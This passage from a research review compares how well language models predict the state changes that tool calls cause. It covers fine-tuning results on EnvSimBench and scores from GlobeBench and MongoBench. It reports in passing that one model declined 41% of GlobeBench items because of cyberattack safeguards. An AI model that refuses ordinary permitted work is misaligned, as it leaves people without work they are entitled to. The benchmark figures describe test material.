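Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on recorded tool calls from environments outside the benchmark, trying several sets of training examples. Reasoning traces are explanations that go through the tool's code step by step before giving the answer.

| Training | Right on 100 unchanged calls | Right on 300 changed calls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
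| None | 51 | 67 | 29.5% |
| 5,000 examples | 99 | 41 | 35.0% |
| 5,000 examples with reasoning traces | 99 | 22 | 30.3% |
| Balance2, 6,230 examples | 99 | 82 | 45.3% |
| Only calls that change the state | 96 | 94 | 47.5% |

Training on 5,000 examples raised the overall score because the model stopped failing on unchanged calls. It got worse on changed calls, with 67 right before training and 41 right on the same set afterwards. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from the training, though Liu and colleagues take the low score after training as confirmation of a "fundamental capability gap".

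The mixture of training examples made a large difference. Balance2 contains 1,000 rejected calls, 1,000 successful calls that change nothing, 2,000 calls that make one or two changes, and 2,230 that make three or more. It is about a quarter larger than the earlier set, but training on it doubled the number of state-changing calls that the model got right.

Liu and colleagues' table shows a higher overall state match for training only on changed calls than for Balance2, although they write that Balance2 scored best of the mixtures they compared. They still have a good reason to prefer Balance2, because the model trained only on changed calls gave wrong replies whenever nothing changed.

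Balance2, the fine-tuned model whose accuracy collapsed between four and five changes, beat the best of the seven large models by 8 to 10 points on calls with up to four changes but lost that lead at five. On calls with 7 to 12 changes it scored 12%, below six of the seven. Training had made it better at writing the reply but not at making the update. At five changes it matched 94% of the replies, so at least 92% of its predictions there were silent errors, in which the reply matched but the update was wrong.

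Liu and colleagues point to the scarcity of training examples with many changes and suggest adding examples with five or more. That could help if the model has seen too few such updates, but it would not help with calls that contain runtime values.

Reasoning traces cut the number of correct changed calls from 41 to 22 when training adjusted all of the model's parameters, but raised it from 28 to 35 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Liu and colleagues suspect that long explanations add noise when the code is short, but they did not test this.

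Balance2's lead over the large models also depends on whether they use reasoning. With reasoning off, Balance2 leads by three points overall. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B scored 43.5%, which leaves Balance2 ahead by seven calls out of 400. This is still a good result for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

### A circular test of usefulness

Liu and colleagues then replaced the group of large models in Song and colleagues' process for producing environments with the Balance2 model. The number of environments that passed the 85% filter rose 6.8%, from 191 to 204, and Liu and colleagues report that costs fell by more than 90%.

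A more lenient checker would also raise the pass rate, so a higher rate does not prove that the environments are better. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter's data resemble the model's training data. A model could therefore agree with the filter because both reflect the same patterns, including the same mistakes. An independent test would run the code of the 204 environments and use human reviewers or separate checks to find faults.

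More importantly, agents can learn from a simulator. Li and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 successful runs from either the real environment or their trained simulator, and in SciWorld the simulated runs worked about as well as the real ones. An imperfect simulator can therefore be useful, at least when it is 98.6% accurate, as this one was in SciWorld. EnvSimBench's best models are far less accurate on calls that change the state.

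### Tests of newer models

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of models released since mid-2026. It has 1,632 items from code, business tools, games, science and dialogue. In each item, the model sees a history of actions and responses and must predict the response to one more action. Saban and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and used a high reasoning setting for the 18 general-purpose ones.

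| What the final action changes | Average success of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One object that it names | 27.1% |
| Two or more objects that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one object that it does not name | 5.1% |

Success was no lower with several named objects than with one. An object can have many fields, so this is not the same as comparing k = 1 with larger values of k. Even so, if models were generally unable to change several things together, success should have fallen at least somewhat. Actions that change nothing score much lower than in EnvSimBench because the model has to predict the response itself and cannot succeed by returning an empty list.

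The 5.1% is weaker evidence that models miss side effects than it looks, because nearly all of the 977 items in that group are long audits, which depend on hidden values that change over hundreds of turns. Average success was about 40% on the group's 14 items with a short history. Saban and colleagues warn that their categories show which kinds of items are difficult, but not that the spread of the changes causes the errors.

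In one audit, requests pass only if their sponsors have enough weighted votes. The weights depend on a number that the history sets or changes 49 times but never prints. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. xAI's Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied every later rule correctly using that wrong value.

Model strength made a large difference on these items. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 34.3% of the actions that change unnamed objects, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 8.4%. The gap is partly due to refusals, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 declined 41% of all items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. Of the 957 items it answered, it got about 45% right, though these items may be easier or harder than average.

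Newer models did not always score higher on GlobeBench. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 25.2% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol from July and GPT-6 Sol from September. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.6%. Saban and colleagues report neither model sizes nor separate reasoning scores, so their results cannot show whether size or reasoning correlates with score. The results do show that current models can differ far more than the seven tested in EnvSimBench did.

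Specialised training did not carry over well. The 35B model from *Qwen-AgentWorld* came 15th with 14.5%, and another specialised simulator came 19th with 5.2%. Saban and colleagues did not test the Qwen model without its simulation training, so the training may still have helped, but not enough to match the stronger general models.

Accuracy varied similarly widely on database queries in November 2026. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could predict what a query would do before it ran. Each of the 300 items combines three or four documented pitfalls in how the database matches records. Accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 92.1%. Models from three developers had proposed the items, and each of these models got between 10% and 31% of its own items wrong, so a model that can write a query may still mispredict its effect.

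None of these tests repeats EnvSimBench's comparison of one, two or five changes on the newer models.

### Running the code

The simplest remedy for the tools in EnvSimBench is to run them, since Python makes five changes as reliably as one. ScratchWorld's virtual machine replays an action in milliseconds, and a database query can run on a copy of the data first.

That option is not always available. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations, proprietary systems, and systems with no public implementation as exceptions. The Qwen Team also wants simulators that can produce situations real software rarely does, such as a search that returns only part of the answer, so the agent must look further. In most of these cases the prompt cannot contain the real code either, so accuracy could well be lower than in EnvSimBench.

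A language model can also write the missing software once, as in Song and colleagues' environments, and a computer can run it from then on. The code may contain mistakes, but they stay the same from call to call, and a programmer can find and correct them.

When real information is available, supplying it can help more than changing the model. Showing the models in CTE-Bench the correct earlier replies raised their scores by 28 to 37 points, while the best and worst of the four models were only 7.4 points apart. In WebShop, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o shop in a simulated version of the store, then replayed its actions in the real one. The replayed actions succeeded 56% as often as GPT-4o did when it shopped directly in the real store. When the simulation started from real search results, that figure rose to nearly 100%.
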